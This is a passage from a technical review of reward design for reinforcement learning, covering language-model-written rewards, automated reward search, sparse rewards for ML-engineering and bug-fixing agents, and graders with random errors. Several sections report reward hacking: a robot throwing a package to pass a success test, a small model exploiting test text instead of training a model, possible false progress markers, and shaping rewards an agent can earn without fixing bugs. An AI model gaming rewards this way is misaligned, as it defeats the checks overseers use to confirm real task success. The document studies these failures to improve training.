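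The 96% for the 8×8 puzzle is strong evidence that the choice among these rewards mattered far more than the seed. But the figure depends on which rewards are compared. If all five had been excellent, success would have varied very little, and the reward's share of that variation could have been close to zero. Something like this happened when another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote ten rewards from fuller instructions. They averaged 99.5% success with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, though an agent would still have failed without a good reward.

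Comparing the reward with the seed is also a weak test, because hardly anyone argues that unlucky starting weights are the main bottleneck in training agents. The algorithm and network size were the same in all 25 runs, so the results can't show how much either matters. Comparing their effects with the reward's would require a grid of rewards against algorithms and another of rewards against network sizes.

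### Tasks where a new reward did not help

The pattern changes for the two simulated robots, which choose continuous movements instead of discrete actions. For both robots, the seed's estimated share is larger than the reward's, and the residual's is the largest, but the intervals are too wide to rank the three firmly.

For the hopping robot, longer training helped much more than a new reward. Extending training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes raised its score from 453 to 882 with the default reward. Revising the reward within the same total of 1,600 episodes brought the score to only 525, because the automatic diagnosis wrongly reported reward hacking. It gave this warning whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, but the hopping task has no definition of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero. After each warning, the language model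 removed useful parts of the reward. The team replaced the check, but the revised rewards still did not clearly improve the robot's score.

In the lava and four-room tasks, the bare reward did best, though the hand-made reward came close in the lava task. Agents could already earn the bare reward fairly often in these tasks, and the added bonuses seem to have hindered them. In the tasks with six rooms or an obstacle in front of the door, no reward produced a success rate above 1%. A better reward might exist, but the results give no particular reason to think the reward was the main problem.

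The benefit of guided revision is also less certain than the jump from 58.3% to 97.6% suggests. When revising, Haiku had more attempts, a diagnosis of the latest trial and a list of common faults. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, giving both versions a full description of the task and the same warnings. They also tried three language models for writing the reward.

| Author of the reward | 8×8 puzzle, one go | 8×8 puzzle, revised | Corridor, one go | Corridor, revised |
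|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

*Success when both versions used the same instructions*

None of the six differences between one-go and revised rewards was statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. A simpler procedure did at least as well with the same number of requests to Haiku and training episodes. It generated two rewards, kept the one that performed better in a trial, and produced two revisions from the results without any diagnosis. It averaged 98.4% on the 8×8 puzzle and 61.7% in the corridor, both higher than guided revision, although these differences were not significant either.

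These controls weaken the case for one way of finding a good reward, but they still support the claim that a good reward helps. On the 8×8 puzzle, every reward-writing procedure in the matched tests averaged at least 79%, compared with 2.3% for the bare reward. The controls also suggest that a more capable language model may write better rewards.

### Searching for a reward automatically

Automated reward design searches over many rewards, training a policy with each and building on the best. The best-known early system, Eureka (2023), used GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots and to revise the most successful reward using statistics from training. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts at reward design on 83% of 29 tasks.

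Rewards from the same batch can differ widely in how well they work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example in which a robot arm has to press a button. Eureka produced eight rewards, all valid code, and trained a policy on each for a million steps with PPO. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

Eureka builds only on the best reward from each round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores all the rewards and their results in a tree. It chooses which branch to extend by Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs that balances high-scoring branches against rarely tried ones, so it can return to an idea that first looked unpromising. The search tests up to 80 rewards on simpler tasks and 512 on tasks that need two robot hands. Since each test requires a training run, the same approach would be very expensive for a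 large language model.

Results here also depend on which model writes the rewards. On a scale where the bare reward scores 0 and an expert's reward scores 1, Eureka averaged 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with the stronger GPT-4o. But this overstates the improvement, because about half of the 2.00 comes from a single cabinet-opening task in which the expert's reward was barely better than the bare one.

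Search can solve the problem of a reward that arrives too rarely to learn from, because that reward can still be good enough for choosing between finished policies. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tabletop robot tasks. Training directly on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise gave a success rate of 17%. Eureka, which uses task scores to choose among more detailed rewards, reached 87%.

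But the search still needs a measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation of Eureka, which can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. If the measure omits something the designer cares about, nothing in the search favours rewards that include it.

In one task, a simulated humanoid robot was instructed to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead, which satisfied the benchmark's test of success. Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent to catch such behaviour. It uses a model that can interpret images to score how well the trained robot follows each part of the instruction and to revise the reward. When one robot pushed the package with its torso, the system changed the reward so that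 forward movement counted only while both hands touched the package.

Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following instructions, against Eureka's 0.47, but it completed fewer tasks (42% against 52%). GPT-5 guided the search and GPT-4.1 judged how well the robots followed instructions, so failures that both models miss could have inflated the instruction-following score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that learned evaluators can themselves become targets once they guide optimisation.

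*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports similar gaps in the benchmarks. Two of its authors watched trained robots and rated how well they did their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on one set of robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks. Nine policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that hopped backwards scored about as well. In a task of scratching a patient's itch, a high-scoring robot at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is a very small sample, but these examples are enough to show that the scores missed something important.

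Even with a detailed description of the goal, a language model may write a reward that matches it poorly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model a detailed account of a known reward and asked it to write its own. They compared how the two rewards ranked the same trajectories, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In an insulin-dosing task, the agreement was only 0.21. It rose to 0.84 when the model instead used the same description to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes and the team fitted a reward to its choices. Both methods still required someone to supply the goal.

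Even an accurate measure of success protects only against problems that can arise during the search. Metoyer searched for a reward that would help agents with two puzzles, including the 8×8 one. The resulting reward gave bonuses for seeing a new view and for the first pickup, drop and use of a door in each episode. All 20 runs with this reward solved the 8×8 puzzle. Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward but added an action that collected all the outstanding bonuses at once. After using it, an agent got nothing further for picking up the key or opening the door. Only 4 of 20 runs solved the puzzle, fewer than the 8 that solved it with the bare reward.

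## Machine-learning and bug-fixing agents that almost never succeed

Language-model agents start with a great deal of knowledge, unlike the puzzle-solving networks, which started with none. But their tasks are much longer. The networks could make an attempt with almost no computation, whereas an agent may have to write and run several programs. In machine-learning engineering, for example, the agent receives a dataset and has to write code that trains a predictive model on it. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang et al., April 2026) compared two rewards for this work at three model sizes.

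### One set of tasks, two rewards

The tasks imitate competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions and win bronze, silver or gold medals. Programs for real competitions took 196 seconds to run on average, which is too slow for this kind of training. The team at Meta built SandMLE, a system in which language models generate small competitions with 50 to 200 data points each. Programs for these run in about 14 seconds. SandMLE runs several baseline methods on each generated competition and uses their scores to set the medal thresholds.

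The team trained three Qwen3 models on 848 such tasks, using GRPO in groups of four attempts for 100 updates. The main runs used this milestone reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.3 × valid + 0.1 × median + 0.2 × bronze + 0.2 × silver + 0.1 × gold

The comparison runs used a sparse reward:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × gold

"Format" is the share of the agent's steps that put its reasoning inside the required tags. Each of the other terms is 1 if the final submission reaches that level and 0 otherwise. Under the milestone reward, a perfectly formatted attempt therefore earns 0.4 for a valid but poor submission, 0.7 for a bronze medal and 1 for gold. Apart from the format term, the reward depends only on the final submission, so the agent can't add to it by repeating a safe action the way the slide-making agent did.

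When no attempt in a group wins gold, the sparse reward still varies with the format term, so it trains the model in formatting. Suppose three of the four attempts use the tags in every step and the fourth uses them in half. After GRPO's rescaling, the first three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, the same as if three attempts had won gold and one had failed.

### Six medals against three

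The team tested every model on 22 real Kaggle competitions. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised training | Sparse reward | Milestone reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

*Tasks on which the model won a medal, out of 22*

For supervised training, the models imitated solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for 60 competitions. Training with the sparse reward worked no better than supervised training for the 8B and 14B models, and it worked worse for the 30B model.

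The 30B model had a medal rate of 13.6% both before and after training with the sparse reward. A separate run with the milestone reward reached 27.3%. Zhou and colleagues describe the difference as a collapse from 27.3% to 13.6%, but the sparse run did not lower the medal rate. Valid submissions rose from 15 to 19 in the sparse run and to 22 in the milestone run.

Winning medals on six tasks against three is weak evidence that the milestone reward is better. In the best case for that reward, its model won medals on the same three tasks as the sparse model and on three more. If each of those three differences were a coin toss, all three would favor the same model one time in four. Across the three model sizes, the totals are 16 medals against 10, and the same best-case calculation gives about 3%. But all the models took the same 22 tests, so their results are not independent, and any task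 that only the sparse model won would weaken the case. At 14B, the sparse model beat the median human competitor on seven tasks, and the milestone model did so on six.

The baseline for the untrained 14B model is also uncertain. The paper lists a total of four medals, but its separate figures amount to six (one bronze, one silver and four golds). The total is probably right, because the model beat the median on only four tasks. If it had won six, neither reward would have improved on the untrained model.

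The benefit also depended on the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its code. With a scaffold called AIDE, which searches through many candidate programs, the 30B model won three medals both before and after milestone training. With another scaffold, AIRA, milestone training raised its medal count from four to six. The untrained 14B model won six medals with AIDE, one more than milestone training achieved with the original scaffold.

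A larger test would still leave the cause unclear, because the sparse reward differs from the milestone reward in two ways. It has no intermediate grades, and it is given only for gold, the top tier. The untrained 30B model won gold on two test tasks but made a valid submission on 15, so an all-or-nothing reward for a valid submission would have been earned far more often. Training a model with a reward of 0.9 for a bronze medal or better, and nothing for lower levels, would help to separate the two explanations. If it did as well as the model trained with the milestone reward, the main problem was the rarity of gold. If it did no better than the model trained with the sparse reward, the intermediate grades probably mattered.

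### Progress markers in a small model's code

An earlier project, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), gave partial credit for steps toward a working program. It used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 Kaggle tasks. The model wrote a plan and a complete program in one response, and half of its prompts asked it to improve an earlier program.

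The obvious reward is the program's score on the competition's test data. But the small model often struggled even to load the data, and a program that crashed at that step got the same reward as one that did everything right and then saved its predictions in the wrong place. This could push the model towards shortcuts. In a task of finding the phrase that expresses a tweet's sentiment, it stopped doing machine learning and wrote code that searched the test text for the phrase that scored best under the competition's scoring formula.

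To tell one failure from another, a second copy of the model added print statements to each program before it ran. One printed "loaded data" after the line that loaded the data, for example, and another printed "trained model" after training. The reward was then

- −10 + 0.1 × (number of markers printed), if the program failed
- the test score, usually between −1 and 1, if it produced a valid submission

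There were seven markers, so a failed program could earn at most −9.3. Partial credit could rank failures without rewarding any of them as much as an ordinary working program. But the scale was flawed on tasks where a lower score is better, because the reward was the negative of the score. Before training, the model averaged 11.48 on a task that involved predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. A submission with that score would have earned −11.48, less than a program that crashed at once. Training nevertheless brought the score on this task down to 1.08.

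The copy that placed the markers had to be separate from the trained model, which would otherwise have controlled its own partial credit. The trained model could then have been rewarded for printing "trained model" even when the program had trained nothing. The researchers never updated the copy, so the reward could not teach it to place false markers. The grader looked for the markers in the program's output, so the trained model could still in principle have printed them itself, and the prompts for improving a program showed it earlier output. But false markers could add at most 0.7 to the reward of a program that still failed.

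The researchers also trained the model without markers and showed the results for three tasks. Average scores rose more slowly, and one run on recognising plant diseases never produced a valid program, a failure that was more common without the markers. The lack of partial credit therefore slowed learning in most runs and stalled it in a few.

### What the larger models lacked

After training, the small model scored 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that the researchers did not train. Yang and colleagues report that the small model beat all the larger models in their main comparison on 8 of the 12 tasks, but it ranks first on only 7 in their published scores.

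This is evidence that practice on a task can make up for size, but the conditions favoured the small model. It trained for one to three days on eight graphics processors for each task, and its result was the best of 128 programs. The researchers rewarded it during training with the same test score they used for the comparison. They also chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid program in 128 attempts, because it could not have made progress otherwise. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that a small model can never do. It also does not compare rewards, since the researchers did not train the larger models under any reward.

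Some of the gains came from a change to the algorithm. The trainer started more programs than it needed and made an update as soon as enough had finished, so slow programs often came too late to count. In the researchers' model of this process, the number of finished programs of type x in a period T is

n(x) = π(x) × T / Δt(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the policy writes such a program and Δt(x) is its running time. If two types are equally likely but one takes 1 second and the other 100, the fast type has 100 times as much influence on the update. Multiplying each program's contribution by its running time cancels the bias, exactly if the formula holds and roughly otherwise.

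Without this correction, the model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64 at predicting which online requests for free pizza would succeed. With the correction, it found slower methods that scored higher, such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The reward was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the training algorithm.

Prompting the model to improve its work also helped, raising scores on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average gain of 8%. The prompts helped most on a leaf-classification task, where lower scores are better. With them, the small trained model scored 0.124, its biggest win over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.436. Without them, it scored 0.469, worse than Claude.

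A follow-up moved running time into the reward. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtracted a charge from the score r of each program:

adjusted reward = r − ρδ

Here δ is the running time and ρ is an estimate of the highest score per second that a policy can achieve. By the definition of ρ, even the best policy averages an adjusted reward of zero, and every other policy averages less. A program that crashes on its first line has a score of 0 and a running time near 0, so its adjusted reward is also about zero, and an agent could match the best policy's average by writing only such programs. The researchers prevented this by setting δ to the full time limit for every failed program and subtracting another 10.

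A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the adjusted reward scored 19.2% better on average within a fixed time budget than one trained on the score alone. That average leaves out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements.

### A 14-billion-parameter model and 280 bugs

Partial credit is harder to design for software bugs because a half-finished repair may not pass any more tests. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source repositories. The agent ran commands in a sealed environment and initially received a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise.

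The first run used plain GRPO with no KL penalty and collapsed within 30 updates. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Groups in which every attempt failed produce no update, so they can't have caused this directly. The collapse must have come from updates on the few groups with mixed results, without a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

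Verma then made five more runs:

| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which limits the updates that most reduce variety | Unstable, but survived |
| 3 | Stronger versions of both, different learning rate | Stable variety, falling reward |
| 4 | Different averaging of the loss, shaping rewards | First stable reward, early overfitting |
| 5 | 280–300 bugs, constant learning rate | Collapse after about 20 updates |
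| 6 | Falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, limit of ten turns | Stable for 146 updates, no new bugs solved |

*Verma's attempts to stabilise training*

Several runs changed more than one thing, although Verma presents this as changing one thing per run. Run 4 introduced both a new reward and a new way of averaging the loss, so its improvement can't be credited to either change alone.

By the end of the sixth run, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, so at most 5% can have fixed their bug. The average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than the 0.20 near the start, and the highest rewards still came from the same bugs. The shaping rewards partly worked, because attempts in a group no longer all scored zero. But they rewarded long outputs, running commands and changing files, and an agent can do all of these without repairing anything. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026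 survey, rates rewards from running the code as the most dependable and recommends other signals as shaping when successes are rare, never as a substitute for correctness.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes another collapse under an all-or-nothing test reward and attributes it to attempts that made progress but earned nothing. Its revised reward gives a fraction α of the full reward to attempts that reach a limit on time, steps or length if their repairs pass all the tests, but a repair that fixes half the problem still gets zero.

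### Why Verma stopped

Verma stopped tuning because the sixth run was stable but the model still wasn't learning. He argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can sometimes do, and this model almost never repaired a whole repository. To support this, he compares a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training on mathematics. With one attempt per problem, training raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. Thirty problems are too few to establish a general rule, and Verma limits his conclusion about bug fixing to the model, tools, reward and tasks he used.

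He recommends on-policy distillation instead. The model being trained, the student, makes its own attempts. For each token the student writes, a stronger model, the teacher, supplies its own probabilities for every possible token at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student can learn from a failed attempt because the feedback comes from the teacher rather than from a test at the end. This works best on tasks that the teacher can solve and the student can't yet. Both models must also divide text into tokens in the same way, or their probabilities will not correspond.

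Verma has not shown that this method solves the bugs. He tested it on school mathematics, where the student was already nearly as good as the teacher. The gain was about one percentage point and was not statistically significant. He also suggests starting with easier practice environments, such as single command-line tasks, before moving to whole repositories.

He lists the sparse reward as a critical cause of the plateau and the model's limited capacity as a major one. The six runs can't separate these causes because they all used the same size of model.

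### Whether a stronger model would have helped

A stronger model succeeds more often, so it receives the same sparse reward more often. *SERA* (2026), a project on training coding agents cheaply, makes the general point that in reinforcement learning a model that starts too weak improves slowly or not at all, while a strong one can keep improving.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues varied model size but not the starting success rate, which the argument depends on. Models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters won three, four and three medals, both before and after training with the same sparse reward and GRPO. The largest model was therefore no better at these tasks to begin with, and it activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

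Claude Sonnet 4.5 won gold on six of the 22 test tasks without this training, compared with two for the untrained 30B model. If every task were equally hard, the share of four-attempt groups without a gold medal would fall from 68% to 28%. But tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that always won gold on six and never on the others would produce no useful groups. Still, a stronger model would probably win gold on some tasks in only some of its attempts. Training such a model with the sparse reward would be the informative experiment.

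However, a high success rate does not guarantee large gains. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the model's success rate on a checked subset of SWE-bench rose from 41.9% to 44.3% over this stage of reinforcement learning. With a different scaffold, it rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. Another language model graded the repairs during training because most tasks had no environment for running tests.

Some bugs were too hard even for this model. Its developers ignored every problem on which none of 16 attempts scored above 0.5, after finding that such problems made training less stable and less effective. The graded scores may be the reason. If the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, training reinforces a repair scored 0.3 over one scored 0.1, although both are probably wrong. Finer scores help only if they track real progress. *SWE-RM* (2025) still favours a trained grader with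 finer scores for software agents, partly because rewards of 0 or 1 slow their improvement and partly because the tests can be faulty.

### A sparse reward that only slowed learning

An agent that rarely succeeds in a single attempt can still keep improving. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to align crystals for experiments. It sees the pattern of spots made by X-rays bouncing off a crystal, and it turns the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes. It has 50 steps to bring a chosen direction of the crystal within 5 degrees of the beam.

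The main reward for step t was

R(t) = 100 × (d(t−1) − d(t)) / (d(0) × √t)

where d is the angle to the nearest target, with another 100 for reaching it. Without the √t, this would be a difference of potentials, and moving towards the target and back would earn nothing. The √t makes each later step count for less, so a retreat costs less than the approach before it. An agent that started 45 degrees away and kept moving 10 degrees closer and back would earn about 12 over 50 steps. That is far below the 100 for finishing, so the loop does little harm.

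The team compared this with a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target, which provides no information about direction. In results averaged over five random seeds on cubic crystals, the agent learned more slowly with this sparse reward but reached the same final performance.

An agent was much more likely to reach this target by chance than to win a gold medal or repair a repository. A cubic crystal has six equivalent directions that count as aligned, and directions within 5 degrees of one of them make up about 1.1% of all directions. Fifty independent random orientations would include an aligned one 44% of the time. The agent's chance was probably lower, because each step is small and its orientations are therefore not independent, but some successes early in training were still likely.

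The algorithm may also have helped. It stored past steps and trained on them repeatedly, so one lucky alignment could contribute to many updates, whereas standard GRPO uses each batch of attempts only briefly. Changes to the learner also clearly mattered on this task with the main reward. Randomly shifting the images during training greatly improved both algorithms Oppliger and colleagues tried, and one trained more stably than the other.

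## Graders that make random mistakes

Even frequent rewards can go to the wrong attempts if the grader makes mistakes. When the mistakes are random, one number calculated from the grader's two error rates predicts whether training will on average help, do nothing or do harm.

The false-positive rate, a, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The false-negative rate, b, is the share of right answers that it rejects. The number is

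J = 1 − a − b

Youden's index, J, is the share of right answers a grader accepts (1 − b) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (a). J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate.

### How errors shrink the signal

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and the grader gives 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. On average, a right answer earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The mean reward over all attempts is

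p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp

The algorithm compares each attempt with this mean, or with an estimate of it from the group. The average differences are

- for a right answer: (1 − b) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p)
- for a wrong answer: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp

With a perfect grader, the scores of right and wrong answers would differ from the mean by 1 − p and −p, so the errors multiply both differences by J. If J is positive, right answers score above the mean and training makes them more likely. If J is negative, the signs swap and training makes wrong answers more likely.

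GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which is √(m(1 − m)) for a mean reward of m. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers minus that of wrong ones is J/σ. The grader's errors change σ too, but σ is never negative, so the sign of this difference still depends only on J.

Take a grader with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, so J is 0.6, and a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time. The mean reward is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Right answers average 0.7, which is 0.45 above the mean, and wrong ones average 0.1, which is 0.15 below it. Dividing by σ, here 0.433, gives average advantages of +1.04 and −0.35. A perfect grader would give +1.73 and −0.58, so the signal has shrunk to exactly 60%. (Usually σ changes as well, and the shrinkage is only roughly J.)

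These are averages, and in this example 30% of the right answers get −0.58, the same as any rejected wrong answer. False positives also produce updates on questions that the policy never solves. With a false-positive rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight wrong answers contain at least one that the grader accepts. A perfect grader would give all eight the same score and leave the policy unchanged. The extra updates favour some wrong answers over others at random.

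### Nothing to learn at J = 0

If the grader accepts 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a is 0.7, b is 0.3 and J is 0. Right and wrong answers both have an average reward of 0.7, which is also the overall mean, so the average advantage of each is zero. Training still changes the policy, unlike when every attempt fails, because about 94% of groups of eight contain both accepted and rejected attempts. Each of these groups moves the policy in a direction unrelated to correctness, so the policy drifts.

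No other algorithm can learn correctness from these rewards. Suppose the policy gives two answers to a question, 12 and 15, and the grader accepts each of them 70% of the time. The rewards would follow the same pattern whether 12 or 15 was right. An algorithm that uses only the questions, answers and rewards must therefore train the policy the same way in both cases. If it makes one answer more likely than the other, that answer is wrong in one of the cases. More attempts would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%, and a critic or better credit assignment cannot supply the missing information.

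In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) apply similar reasoning to graders that accept every right answer and some wrong ones. They prove that the complete training record, including every reward and gradient, has the same distribution whichever of the accepted answers are right. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot detect whether the grader is accepting wrong answers.

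Accuracy can still rise when J = 0, as it did in some experiments with random rewards, even though the rewards carry no information about correctness. A negative J does carry information, because someone who knew that a grader's J was −0.6 could swap its verdicts and get a J of +0.6.

If the error rates are known, the algorithm can correct for them by replacing each reward r with

(r − a) / J

In the example with a J of 0.6, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. Right answers average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The corrected rewards vary more as J shrinks, and at J = 0 the formula divides by zero. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the correction, so the correction has to come after the rescaling.

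El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapted such corrections from supervised learning. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models, which are graders trained to score answers, and correcting for those errors improved results by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths tasks and 1.5 on code. Changing the algorithm can therefore make up for some of a grader's errors, but someone first has to measure the error rates on answers whose correctness is known.

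### A test on Python problems

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the prediction by adding errors to a grader. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using GRPO in groups of eight without a KL penalty. They ran a set of tests to decide whether each program was right, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Only the error rates changed between settings. Each run made two passes through 10,239 training problems, and the team averaged five runs per setting.

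| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |

*Accuracy on 594 new problems, graded without added errors*

Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive J, barely moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1. The collapse is surprisingly complete for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses. The software gave zero to any response that ran past the length limit, even one heading for a right answer, and these extra false negatives would have lowered J further.

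The title of the paper refers to a stronger prediction, that errors change the rate of learning but not its fate. To see where it comes from, imagine a policy that chooses between one right and one wrong answer. The success rate p then rises at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

This is positive whenever J is positive and p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the policy eventually reaches 100% with a noisy grader, just as it does with a perfect one. With a J of 0.5, it would take roughly twice as long. The runs ended after 1,410 updates with clearly different accuracies. They confirm that noise slows learning, but they were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

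At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, by 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems. The paper connects this to the speed of learning late in training. But by its own formulas, late learning is faster without false negatives, which would favour the setting that did worse.

GRPO's rescaling early in training is a better explanation. The untrained model solves about 13% of the problems, so with 70% false positives only about 17% of the rewarded programs are right, whereas with only false negatives all of them are. If every problem had the same success rate of 12.8%, the average gap in advantage between right and wrong programs in groups of eight would be 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives, compared with 2.26 for a perfect grader. At a success rate of 50%, the gaps with false negatives and false positives would be equal, and above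 50% the gap would be larger with false positives. False positives may therefore do more harm than false negatives only when the model fails most of its tasks.

J also matters outside GRPO and language models. A proof in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) requires the same quantity to be positive for Q-learning, an older method that estimates the long-run value of each action.

### Studies that seem to disagree

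Other experiments found much more tolerance for errors, or much less, than J alone predicts.

| Model and task | Errors added | J | Score with errors | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 40% of questions flipped | 0.2 | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 30% of questions flipped | 0.4 | 0% | well below Qwen's |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 40% of groups flipped | 0.2 | 81.7% | 90.0% |
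| Qwen3 8B, Python | 30% of groups flipped | 0.4 | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of single attempts flipped | 0.8 | 86.4% | 90.0% |

*Peak scores, except for Llama, whose accuracy fell to zero*

The maths results come from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained both models with PPO, using four attempts per question and no KL penalty, and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They reversed the rewards of all four attempts for a random share f of questions, so both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f. The Python results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They used GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, and their score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for responses without a code block.

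The effect of random mistakes can depend on the model. Llama collapsed at a J of 0.4, where the formula predicts only slower learning, while Qwen did well at 0.2. Lv and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training. Qwen's accuracy started at 5%, but it may not have needed much information from the rewards to improve. When the team rewarded phrases such as "we know that" regardless of correctness, Qwen's accuracy peaked at 70.2%, close to the 72.0% it reached with 40% of the questions flipped. Qwen could therefore have made most of the gain to 72.0% without learning which answers were right.

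Random variation may also have hurt Llama more. The formula describes the average update, which for a model that rarely succeeds is small compared with the variation around it. PPO could have made this worse. When all four attempts at a question fail and the rewards are flipped, all four wrong answers earn 1. GRPO would ignore the group, but PPO would reinforce all four because its critic had predicted a lower reward. Unflipped groups push the policy the other way, so the effects tend to cancel over many questions, but without a KL penalty nothing pulls the policy back if it drifts in the meantime. Lv and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but running Llama with GRPO and the same flips would test it.

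Plesner and colleagues trained on only 374 problems. Over about 260 batches of 48, each problem came up around 33 times, with new random errors each time, so the errors could average out. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, each problem came up twice. This may be why they lost more than a quarter of the improvement from training at a J of 0.7, while the late scores of Plesner and colleagues at a J of 0.6 were within a point of those from training without errors. However, the confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 test problems.

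Repeated questions can't explain the maths result. Lv's team saw Qwen level off within 150 updates of at most 128 questions each, so it had needed at most about a third of their 57,000 questions by then.

**The KL penalty.** The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. With a KL penalty, training settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles closer to the starting model, however long training continues. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors then make the final accuracy strictly lower, although it still exceeds the starting model's as long as J is positive.

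Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and ran their own experiments, in which randomly flipping the grader's verdicts lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs left out the cap on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it in a short test raised the score with flipped verdicts by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the algorithm's settings.

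### Single attempts and whole groups

Flipping the grades on 10% of single attempts lowered Qwen3's peak score by 3.6 points, while flipping them on 10% of whole groups lowered it by 0.9. For GLM4 9B, the losses were 3.9 and 0.5 points. J was 0.8 in every case. Most of the single-attempt settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but flipping single attempts lowered the score more for both models.

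Reversing a whole group turns every advantage into its exact opposite. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is

(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A

This is the original advantage multiplied by J. The attempts in a group either keep their ranking or reverse it completely, and a group with equal rewards still has equal rewards after the flip.

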